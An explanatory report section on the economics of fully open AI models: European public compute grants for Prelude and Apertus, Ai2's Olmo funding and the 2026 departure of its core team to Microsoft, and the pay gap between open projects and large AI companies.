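Prelude relies heavily on other open projects. Its design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, and its training data includes collections from Nvidia and Ai2. About 80 percent of the data is English, mathematics and code, and the remaining 20 percent covers some 35 other languages. That 20 percent is about 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion in languages other than English for Apertus.

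The consortium released Prelude's weights, copies of the model from many points in training, the code, the settings, the training logs and the test results, all under a licence that allows commercial use. It also released the data for the main phase of training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) points out that the data for the final phase is still missing. According to the OpenEuroLLM model card, that phase was planned to cover the last fifth of the run, so outsiders can study most of Prelude's training but cannot yet repeat it all.

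Prelude is also far from being an assistant, because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes it as a base for further research, warns against using it as a chatbot, and promises a post-trained version within weeks. Someone would still have to test that version for safety, connect it to search and other tools, host it, and fix it when it fails.

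EuroLLM, a separate European project that also trained its models on EU supercomputers, has got further with this and released instruction-following versions with 9 billion and 22 billion weights. The Apertus team tested an early version of the larger model and found it better than Apertus 70B on three of five sets of mathematics problems but worse on most tests of knowledge. The two European projects cooperate, but they have used scarce compute to train models of almost the same size.

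### How governments award compute

Researchers usually apply for supercomputer time the way they apply for other grants. They describe a project, request a number of GPU-hours on a particular machine and wait for a committee to choose among the applicants. The winners get a fixed number of GPU-hours to use before a deadline.

A project may need several such grants. In May 2025 OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM together won 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo to generate artificial training text in 40 European languages, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025). In December, EuroHPC, the EU body that shares out time on European supercomputers, gave OpenEuroLLM more than 10 million hours across four machines, which OpenEuroLLM (2025) described as the first such award to an AI project. Three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026),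 Hajič still called finding enough compute for the final models a significant challenge.

Sedlák reports in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* that Leonardo has A100 chips, the type that trained BLOOM. As a rough estimate, Prelude would have needed about 1.5 million GPU-hours at BLOOM's average speed. OpenEuroLLM has begun a model with 32 billion weights, which would need about 5.4 million GPU-hours to train on the same amount of text. Newer chips on the other machines would shorten this, but the two final runs could still use a large part of the award, before counting experiments, post-training or failed attempts.

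Supercomputers also serve many research groups at once, so users queue their jobs and the system stops each one after a set time. This suits a weather simulation that finishes overnight, but a training run lasts for months. For Apertus, CSCS set aside a separate queue with spare machines and raised the time limit to 48 hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a well-prepared run would take 90 days, which means at least 45 jobs in a row at that limit. Each job queued the next one once it was running properly, and saved the model a few minutes before its time ran out.

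The machines needed a lot of repair as well. Training was slow and erratic until the engineers moved the data to faster storage and worked around a fault in Nvidia's GPU driver. A bug in the Linux kernel crashed some machines until CSCS patched it. This work will help later users of Alps, but OpenEuroLLM has to repeat some of it elsewhere because its award covers four supercomputers. The project has written software that works on different machines and copied its data to several of them.

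Fixed grants suit a single pretraining run quite well. Developers can calculate the number of operations in advance, show a committee the calculation and stop when the run ends. Experiments are harder to plan in an application because researchers choose each one based on the last one's results, and a new method may make the plan obsolete, as happened to BLOOM during training. Commercial laboratories can change direction without a new application. Hosting a model is even harder to fit into a grant because it has no end date.

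When a computing grant runs out, a project may have to move to another supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes an Italian project that had trained a model on Leonardo and, as its allocation neared its end, applied to continue on MareNostrum in Spain. MareNostrum has newer chips, but the team could not simply stay on Leonardo.

### The case for public money

Public money can pay for things that companies have little reason to share. In its first year, OpenEuroLLM produced a catalogue of training data, sets of small models for comparing training methods and, with partners, a large collection of permissively licensed text. AI Singapore has adapted Apertus for a version of its SEA-LION model, and EPFL has used it in a framework for building medical models. This work has already saved other developers money, and it remains useful after the models fall behind,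 much as EleutherAI's data and tests have remained useful.

The argument that small languages need public models is strong for some languages and weak for others. Companies are unlikely to earn much from Romansh, and Apertus translates it better than Llama does. But Llama scored higher on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, which covered English and all four national languages. A canton that works only in German, French or Italian may therefore do as well or better with a company's free model. The languages that justify the project also make up a rather small share of Prelude's data.

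Outsiders can scrutinise Apertus more fully than they can open-weight models. They can check which websites it was trained on, whether its developers respected the site owners' wishes and how much text it memorised. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that his team chose it for this reason, since researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. This openness rules out some useful data. It mostly benefits researchers, regulators and authors, who don't buy AI services in large amounts, so public money is a natural way to pay for it. The US government has taken a similar view in its grant to Ai2.

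The main objection is that nobody receives money to turn these models into services. This is largely true of BLOOM, whose team broke up, and so far of Prelude. Mozilla asked 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models, and they mentioned the cost of computing (27 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and the complexity of running a model (23 percent) more often than poor performance (17 percent). A pretraining grant helps with none of the first three. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip made the same point to Ibrahim after a wrong answer about Zurich's population was traced partly to the search software around Apertus, which had picked an outdated source.

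Apertus partly answers the objection. Its public team did the post-training and has kept releasing versions, and companies such as Artificialy adapt the model for paying clients. Lavrovsky argues that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to build on. This arrangement can work where a client has a clear need and a budget, as Ticino does. But it also means that the public model reaches people mainly through companies, which will often choose a stronger open-weight model instead.

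The team is now seeking user feedback, another thing that services provide. In September 2026 it agreed to work with Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email. Users of Proton's AI assistant, Lumo, can choose to send feedback that the researchers will use to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This voluntary scheme will probably gather far less feedback than closed laboratories do, but it costs the public nothing and doesn't depend on the next grant of computer time.

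## Ai2 and Olmo: a charity-funded lab that lost its core team

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014, a year before OpenAI began. Allen died in 2018 and left money that still supports the institute, a non-profit with about 200 staff. Some staff work on satellite maps, climate models, robots and tools for scientists, but Ai2 is best known for its fully open language models.

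BigScience had a grant of supercomputer time and broke up after finishing BLOOM. Ai2 could also pay permanent salaries, so it kept a team together from one model to the next, but the core of that team left for Microsoft in the first half of 2026.

### Olmo and Tülu

Ai2's two main families of language models are Olmo and Tülu. For Olmo, it does everything itself, from choosing the training text to post-training. Tülu is a set of post-training recipes, which Ai2 has also applied to models that other developers pretrained. According to *Farewell Ai2* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert's account of working there, the team behind Tülu 3, released in autumn 2024, tried to post-train Meta's pretrained Llama 3 better than Meta had. The Associated Press reported that the largest version of Tülu 3, with 405 billion weights, rivalled models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on several tests.

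The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rely heavily on this training. Lambert admits that Ai2 reacted to them too slowly, although it had been doing similar work.

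Ai2 released the first Olmo in early 2024. For the next generation, OLMo 2, it trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 5 trillion tokens. Ai2 describes these models as competitive with open-weight models from Meta and Mistral on English academic tests.

### What Olmo 3 achieved

Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by July 2025, but it came out on November 20. By then the team had taken what Lambert calls a "slim chance" to train a bigger model. Olmo 3 has two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

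Ai2 published each stage of training separately, so outside researchers can download the model at any stage and continue from there. After pretraining came a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text, and then training on long documents, which produced the base model. The team then made three kinds of model from the base model. One gives short, direct answers, one reasons at length, and one went straight to reinforcement learning so that researchers could study the effect of that step alone.

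The larger model's pretraining used a little under 6 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per weight per token, that is about 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of what Apertus 70B took and a hundredth of a 10^26-operation run.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) presents its larger reasoning model as the strongest fully open one released by then. Rivals of about the same size included the open-weight models Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Gemma 3 27B from Google. Lambert writes that Ai2's models were plainly "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of their own size.

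Olmo 3 also depended on companies' models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), the post-training recipes for the short-answer and reasoning versions used distillation from a range of leading open and closed models. A lab repeating the whole process from scratch would need access to those models, or at least to the text Ai2 collected from them, which Ai2 has released.

In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, an update that took 21 more days of training on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, the most that all the contributors to INTELLECT-1 could have supplied over its entire run.

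Google engineers used Ai2's published data to train the smaller Olmo 3 again from scratch, with Google's own chips and software. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how they repeated the pretraining and the shorter stage after it, and matched the original on text that neither model had been trained on. Ai2's team is among the credited authors, so this wasn't a fully independent check. Google chose Olmo because it was a strong model with public data, settings and logs, which let the engineers compare their results with the original at every step.

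Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies that would have been difficult or impossible with a closed model. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data and compared snapshots of the model from different points in training. They found that reworded copies of test questions in the data can make a model's improvement look larger than it is. Another group studied how models reason about drug names, using Olmo 3 and an Ai2 program that searches very large text collections. Ai2 chose these examples to support its argument, but both studies did need the training data.

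### Where the money comes from

Allen's company, Vulcan, paid for Ai2 at first, and his estate took over after his death. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that was created on Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025. The fund also supports bioscience and environmental work. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with funding for individual projects that the institute proposes. GeekWire's unnamed sources expected future support to favour practical uses of AI over building open models.

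Even a generous patron this large could not pay for frontier work. If the fund spent 5 percent of its assets a year, about the legal minimum for US private foundations, it would have roughly $155 million a year for all its causes. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

Ai2 also has large-scale support from the US government and Nvidia. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to contribute $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 leads the project and has to build fully open models that help scientists search the literature, write code and analyse data, first in materials science and biology. Teams at four universities, in Washington, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico, share the support.

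The $152 million comes to $30.4 million a year. The table compares this with some other costs. The estimates for training runs use the same GPU prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assumed.

| Cost | Amount | Equivalent in years of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run the size of Olmo 3 32B | about $2.5 million | one month |
| The same run with the experiments behind it | about $14 million | five and a half months |
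| 200 salaries at the rate Ai2 offers a new postdoctoral researcher | about $32 million | just over one year |
| MiniMax's research compute, January to September 2025 | $142 million | almost five years |
| Final run of 10^26 operations | about $250 million | eight years |
| Anthropic's compute, July to September 2026 | nearly $10 billion | more than 300 years |

The second row relies on an internal estimate in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82 percent of a training effort. That leaves 18 percent for the final run, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai. Ai2 uses the figure to argue for openness. Only a closed laboratory's own staff learn from its failed experiments, but when Ai2 publishes a failed experiment, other laboratories don't have to pay to repeat it. This is a good argument where they would otherwise have run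 the same experiment, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

The grant is therefore large enough for models like Olmo 3 but far too small for frontier models. It also could not support the institute alone, because the salaries in the table would exceed it even before counting benefits and better-paid senior staff. Ai2 still needs Allen's fund for most of its other costs.

Half of the grant also depends on Nvidia's interest in open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had publicly backed the project, resigned in November 2026. Lambert called this a major setback for American open models, but he thinks Nvidia still benefits financially from them because they keep its customer base from shrinking to a few large companies that design their own chips.

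### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. His last day was March 13. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, also left. Peter Clark, one of Ai2's first employees, became interim chief executive, as he had in 2022 when the founding chief executive left.

Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, explained the decision to GeekWire. Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on compute. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. He added that Ai2 would continue with Olmo, and that every programme planned for 2026 was already fully funded.

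Hilf also said that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. The talks must have begun around September 2025, shortly after Ai2 won the grant, and continued after the successful release of Olmo 3 two months later.

Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with two of Ai2's research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led Olmo and was one of the lead researchers on the OMAI grant. Krishna had led Molmo, Ai2's family of models that work with images as well as text. Both had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's conference the week before. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

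By May 15, at least ten former Ai2 people were at Microsoft, according to GeekWire. The other six were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. GeekWire described the group as including the core of the Olmo effort. They joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Microsoft formed that team in November 2025 and wants its own advanced models so it can rely less on OpenAI.

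Ai2 called this "a small number of departures". That is accurate, since ten people are only about 5 percent of its staff, but it leaves out what they knew. A training run depends on hundreds of decisions about data, code and hardware, and people who have made them before can avoid many mistakes. Ai2 publishes more of this knowledge than almost any other laboratory. Its code and logs should help new staff take over, but they can't replace the judgement of people who have trained several models together.

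Noah Smith, who leads the OMAI project, stayed at Ai2, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned as its research lead. On May 7, Ai2 announced that OMAI's first computing cluster, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips, was running. Beltagy said the team's plans included larger pretraining runs, new model designs and reinforcement learning.

Lambert, who had organised much of the post-training for Tülu and Olmo, left around the middle of the year. He wrote that changes had clearly been coming since the release of Olmo 3, and that he never got another big post-training project started. He remained fond of Ai2, thought it had plenty of resources for good research, and urged it to stay ambitious during what he called its "rebuild". But he thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading labs as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

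By June it was uncertain whether Ai2 would train another Olmo from scratch. Hilf and Beltagy had indicated that it would, but most of the leaders of earlier versions had left, and the main backer reportedly preferred practical projects. Ai2 could instead adapt another developer's pretrained model, as it had done with Tülu, and keep the Olmo name at much lower cost.

### What Ai2 has released since

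Ai2 still pretrains its own models, but those it has released since the departures are small. On November 30, 2026, it published Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents them as a successor to EleutherAI's Pythia, whose largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU. As EleutherAI did with Pythia, Ai2 trained every size with the same recipe and released snapshots from throughout training, 1,707 in all.

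The models have a newer design than Pythia's. In an ordinary language model, each layer compares a token with all the earlier ones, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. In Olmicro, four-fifths of the layers keep a running summary of a fixed size instead. The models therefore need less memory for long texts, and they can handle up to 64,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Pythia.

Olmicro 2.7B did well for its size and cost. On Ai2's own set of tests it averaged 56.5 points, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly larger model trained on more than twice as much text. Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Researchers who can only afford small experiments need small models' results to predict larger ones in this way.

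Training the largest model took about a week on 128 GPUs, or 21,500 GPU-hours. At about $6 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Cruz's estimate for slightly older chips, this would cost about $130,000. The smallest model took one day on eight GPUs, which would cost about $1,200, and many university groups could afford to repeat it. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest run took about 8.5 × 10^22 operations, more than INTELLECT-1 or GPT-NeoX-20B but about a twelfth of Olmo 3 32B.

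Three other releases followed in the same week:

- DR Tulu 2, on December 1, is an agent with 4 billion weights that searches for sources and writes up answers to research questions. It beat earlier open agents of this kind on nine of ten tests.
- MolmoWeb 2 is an agent that finds its way around websites.
- Molmo 3, on December 3, works with images and video and can reason about the position of objects in three dimensions, according to Wiggers (2026), in *Molmo 3*.

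DR Tulu 2 is a good example of research that a laboratory with little money has particular reason to do. An agent learns to do research by practising, and each attempt may involve more than 100 web searches, which commercial search services charge for. Ai2 collected suitable web pages in advance and let the agent search those instead. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (2026) reports that this cut search fees in Ai2's experiments from $4,548 to $17.52, and the time spent waiting for searches in each attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The agent then did as well on the live web as the practice runs had suggested. Ai2 has also released the practice environments, so other groups can make the same savings.

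Olmo 3 had no larger successor by early December 2026, more than a year after its release, but Ai2 is preparing one. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software, released on October 1, as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. The software is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so cost less to train than their size suggests. Ai2 designed it for models with up to about a trillion weights, but has not announced plans to train one that large, and the design limit does not show that it could afford to.

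Much of Ai2's other recent work is practical. Of the nine projects and events it announced between August and November 2026, six concerned robots, climate, satellite data or tools for scientists. One was a climate model for which Google is providing about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). This focus fits the prediction that project money would favour applications, but it is weak evidence of a change because Ai2 worked on the environment and on science tools for years before the fund began asking for proposals.

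### Why the Olmo team left

Hilf's explanation, the cost of compute, is correct but incomplete. A non-profit that gives its models away has no revenue like Anthropic's to pay for the next one, so every increase in scale needs a larger gift. Only a donor prepared to spend billions of dollars a year could replace that revenue, and even one year of such spending would use up much of Allen's fund.

But the cost of building frontier models can't explain the timing of the team's departure, because Ai2 was far behind the largest laboratories throughout Olmo's history and these researchers stayed for several versions. Between August 2025 and March 2026, however, their main backer began to move away from an assured annual budget, and Microsoft set up a well-funded team that needed people who could train models from scratch.

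The account of the funding change comes from unnamed people. A spokesperson for the fund told GeekWire that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy. Hilf stressed that the money for 2026 was secure. Both statements are consistent with the reported move to proposals and with researchers worrying about 2027. Proposals also suit this research badly, because experiments are as hard to plan in a funding proposal as in an application for supercomputer time.

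Farhadi attributed his move to ambition, writing that Microsoft offered the chance to work on something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". When he left, he praised Ai2 and said it was in a strong position. People who change jobs rarely criticise their old employer in public, so his praise doesn't rule out frustration over money. Ambition and cost are also hard to separate, because Ai2 could not afford the research he wanted to do.

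None of the ten said publicly that pay was a reason for leaving, but it may well have played a part. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertised a postdoctoral post at $159,650, far below what large AI companies offer experienced researchers, and Lambert wrote that money was drawing many would-be professors into industry. Outsiders can't tell how much pay mattered without knowing what Microsoft offered.

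Clark sees less conflict between openness and ambition than Hilf does. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published in May, he argued that Olmo, Molmo and similar projects proved a laboratory could be open and "still operate at the frontier". This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's judgement of the same models, unless Clark meant the frontier of research methods. If so, his case is reasonable, since Tülu 3's work on verifiable rewards was timely and DR Tulu 2 leads open agents in its field.

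Hilf's argument is therefore a strong reason for a charity not to try to match Claude or GPT. It is a much weaker reason to stop training models of Olmo 3's size, because the OMAI grant alone could pay for one such effort a year and leave more than half of its annual money for other work. Ai2's harder problem is keeping the people who can train them. Hilf told GeekWire that the next chief executive should combine scientific depth, experience of running a non-profit and a passion for open science, and acknowledged that few people do. Clark was still the interim chief executive in late summer, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*.

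## Meta's hiring in 2025: the pay open projects are up against

Microsoft has not published what it paid the ten people who left Ai2, but Meta's recruiting a year earlier gives some idea of what large companies will spend on AI researchers. Meta had lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and did much of the recruiting himself. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, he visited some researchers at home and sometimes brought home-made soup.

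### What Meta offered

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a staff meeting that Altman was "just being dishonest" in suggesting that everyone got such an offer, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. But Bosworth also said that some new hires had received $100 million in total pay, not as a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

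*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers were real and thought them cheap beside the value such people create. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. Both companies therefore accept that a few people could earn about $100 million, but disagree about how many and what the money was for.

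The packages combined cash with Meta shares and usually covered four years. Wired's unnamed sources described at least ten offers to OpenAI staff, worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year (Telecomlive's *Meta offering OpenAI researchers up to $300 million* repeats the report). Paying so much in the first year is unusual, because most companies hand over shares in instalments and employees who leave lose the rest. Meta also compensated recruits for shares they gave up at their old employers. Meta's shares are publicly traded, so its staff can sell them as soon as they receive them, while staff at private companies such as OpenAI usually can't.

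SemiAnalysis put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years. That is $50 million a year, about three times what the median chief executive of a large American company earned in 2024 ($17.1 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Ruoming Pang, who led the development of Apple's AI models, reportedly got a deal worth about $200 million, and Apple did not try to match it.

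Matt Deitke's case is closer to the open projects. GeekWire confirmed that he worked at Ai2 before co-founding Vercept, a Seattle start-up, in 2024, and that he joined Meta in July 2025, when he was 24. Zuckerberg first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years (*AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times). Deitke refused because he wanted to stay at Vercept. After meeting him in person, Zuckerberg doubled the offer to about $250 million, with up to $100 million in the first year (Spotmedia, citing the New York Times).

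Vercept's chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, wrote that the "comp rumors are true" but gave no figure. Deitke confirmed only that Zuckerberg had contacted him and that an offer followed. The newspaper attributed the amounts to people it did not name. If the amounts are right, Meta promised one researcher about $100 million more than the National Science Foundation and Nvidia have together promised to Ai2's OMAI project over five years. Deitke had already left Ai2 before Meta's offer, for a start-up he helped to found.

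The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It was worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, and Tulloch turned it down, according to Entrepreneur. Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer*. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later on unreported terms.

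### How rivals answered, and why the sums made sense to them

Altman had said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within days several researchers left, and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote an anguished memo to staff (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI told some employees it would raise their pay, even though its spending on stock awards had already grown more than fivefold the year before (Muppidi, *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*). It also let new employees collect their shares sooner and paid bonuses of up to $1.5 million to people who stayed.

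Microsoft's AI division also hired more than 20 people from Google, and Elon Musk's xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Meta hired Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the two investors who had backed the company behind llama.cpp.

High pay did not stop researchers from leaving Meta. By one count that 宁明亮Seerning quotes, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, though some of those who left may have lost their jobs rather than resigned. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent over the same period, and partly because of that growth, half of its researchers had been there for less than ten months.

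These offers make more sense when compared with the cost of the machines. Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of that, so a researcher who made the equipment even 0.1 percent more productive would repay the cost. 宁明亮Seerning adds that companies also bid defensively, based on what they would lose if a rival hired the person.

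The same calculation shows why open projects can't compete on pay. A researcher who cut 1 percent from the spending of Ai2's OMAI grant would save about $300,000 a year, while the same improvement at Meta would be worth $720 million. The improvement may be worth far more to others once it is published, but they don't pay the researcher's salary.

### Ordinary pay in 2026

Probably only a few dozen people received offers like Deitke's. Most researchers choosing between an open project and a large company face a smaller pay gap. The table shows this gap relative to the $159,650 that Ai2 advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in late 2026.

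| Who | Pay per year | What it includes | Multiple of the Ai2 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 postdoctoral researcher, 2026 | $159,650 | Salary | 1 |
| Meta research scientist, median, 2025 | about $400,000 | Reported pay | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, average employee, July to September 2026 | about $1.3 million, at the quarter's rate | Salary, bonus, benefits, payroll tax and stock | 8 |
| OpenAI, average employee, 2025 | $1.5 million | Stock alone | 9 |
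| OpenAI's British company, average employee, 2025 | £2.3 million, or about $3 million | Salary, pension, benefits and stock | 19 |
| Matt Deitke, 2025 | $62.5 million | Reported cash and stock, averaged over four years | 390 |

The Meta figure comes from Fortune (2025), which gave a range from $305,000 for mid-level research scientists to $581,000 for senior ones. The OpenAI average comes from *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The British figure comes from *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), which draws on company accounts covering 110 staff.

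Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates the cost at $107,000 per worker per month. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the time, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026).

These averages are a rough guide to what a new researcher would get. They include lawyers and sales staff, and a few very large awards pull them up. They also include people with long careers, whereas a postdoctoral post is a first job. The stock could also lose value if the share price falls. The three- or fourfold rise that EleutherAI's departing staff got may be the fairest comparison, because it compares the same people's pay before and after they left.

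Stock accounts for most of the gap. It made up about 65 percent of staff costs at both OpenAI's British company and Anthropic, where it was $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion staff bill for the third quarter. Without stock, Anthropic spent about $450,000 a year on each employee, less than three times the Ai2 salary. According to Fore, OpenAI's salaries for many jobs start at just over $200,000, about a quarter more than Ai2 offers. Ai2 and EleutherAI are charities and have no shares to give, but an open-weight start-up can use stock to compete for staff, provided that investors expect it to make money one day.

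Professors also earn less than researchers at large technology companies. In the Computing Research Association's salary surveys, American computer science professors mostly earn between $110,000 and $250,000 for a nine-month academic year, depending on rank and university. Ai2 therefore pays a new researcher about what a university would. Some senior researchers avoid choosing between a university and a company by working for both, as the three professors who left Ai2 for Microsoft do.

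Chinese pay has risen in the same way, and many of the companies bidding there release open-weight models. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese market, describes a pyramid:

- A few people at each company earn 100 million yuan a year or more (about $14 million).
- Ten to twenty at each large company earn over 10 million yuan.
- A few dozen star graduates at each start on 5 million yuan or more.
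- Ordinary model researchers, the largest group, earn 2 to 3 million yuan, or roughly $280,000 to $430,000. The lower end was about 1 million yuan a year earlier.
- Doctoral interns in the most sought-after teams earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day.

An intern paid 5,000 yuan a day would earn about $170,000 in a year, slightly more than Ai2's postdoctoral researcher. The article also quotes a headhunter who thinks that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining run. Companies pay for what those people remember about failed experiments, data mixtures and settings, and they take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. One researcher who had worked on Z.ai's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot and is listed as an author on its Kimi K3 report.

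### Where AI researchers go

Researchers were moving to industry long before Meta's offers. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 21 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, and nearly 70 percent did in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* shows a similar trend in data from the same annual survey of university departments. Industry and academia each took about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in 2011, but by 2022 industry took 71 percent and academia 20 percent.

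Pay rose over the same years, though in smaller steps. DeepMind spent about $345,000 per employee around the time Google bought it in 2014, top researchers earned as much as $500,000 by 2017, and senior engineers were getting more than $700,000 by about 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Researchers also move to industry because universities open few permanent posts each year.

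Professors and other established researchers have moved as well. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked researchers' careers through their publications and found a growing net flow from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers were more likely to leave if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, or if their papers were highly cited.

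The study then compared changes in citations for researchers who moved to a company and similar researchers who stayed. Those who moved gained influence at first, but the gain shrank the longer they worked there. More computing power and well-known colleagues could explain the early rise, and secrecy or product work the later decline, but citation counts aren't enough to tell which of these was responsible. The data predate ChatGPT, when large laboratories published much more about their best models than they do now, so the decline may well be steeper for people who have moved since.

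Researchers can sometimes do open work while earning a company salary. Companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia pay researchers to build models that anyone can download, and Gerganov's team still develops llama.cpp as Hugging Face employees. Researchers who want to publish training data as well as weights have fewer employers to choose from.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) measures how much less pay scientists accept for the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries across people can hide this pay cut, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

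Stern avoided this by surveying biologists who had recently finished postdoctoral work and had received several job offers. He compared the offers made to the same person:

log(salary offered) = the person's ability + β × (freedom to publish) + other features of the job

The ability term is the same for all of one person's offers, so comparing those offers cancels it and leaves β, the change in salary that goes with freedom to publish. Stern found that β was clearly negative. Employers that let scientists publish offered about a quarter less, even when he left out university jobs. The difference showed up only when he compared offers to the same person.

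Sauermann and Roach (2014) qualified this in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*. They asked a large sample of American science and engineering doctoral students who were about to look for work how they would weigh jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid jobs that did not. Most preferred to publish, but some would give up a good deal of money to do so and others almost none. Stern's quarter is therefore an average across people who value publishing quite differently.

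Neither study was about AI researchers, and the sums in AI are much larger, but Stern's discount is still a useful yardstick. A scientist who would accept a quarter less pay in order to publish would find Ai2's $159,650 as attractive as a closed job at about $213,000, which is close to the starting salary for many jobs at OpenAI before stock. With stock included, the same scientist would have to give up 60 percent of the median Meta research scientist's pay to work at Ai2, or almost 90 percent of the average at Anthropic.

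An open project needs to persuade only a few researchers, however. The core team of a model like Olmo 3 is a few dozen people, and thousands of students finish relevant degrees every year. If even a small share of them care about open work as strongly as the most committed students in Sauermann and Roach's survey, a project could fill its junior posts. Keeping people for ten years is harder, because someone who was willing to give up $50,000 a year as a new graduate may not be willing to give up $1 million a year once they have children and a mortgage.

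### Publication, credit and access to compute

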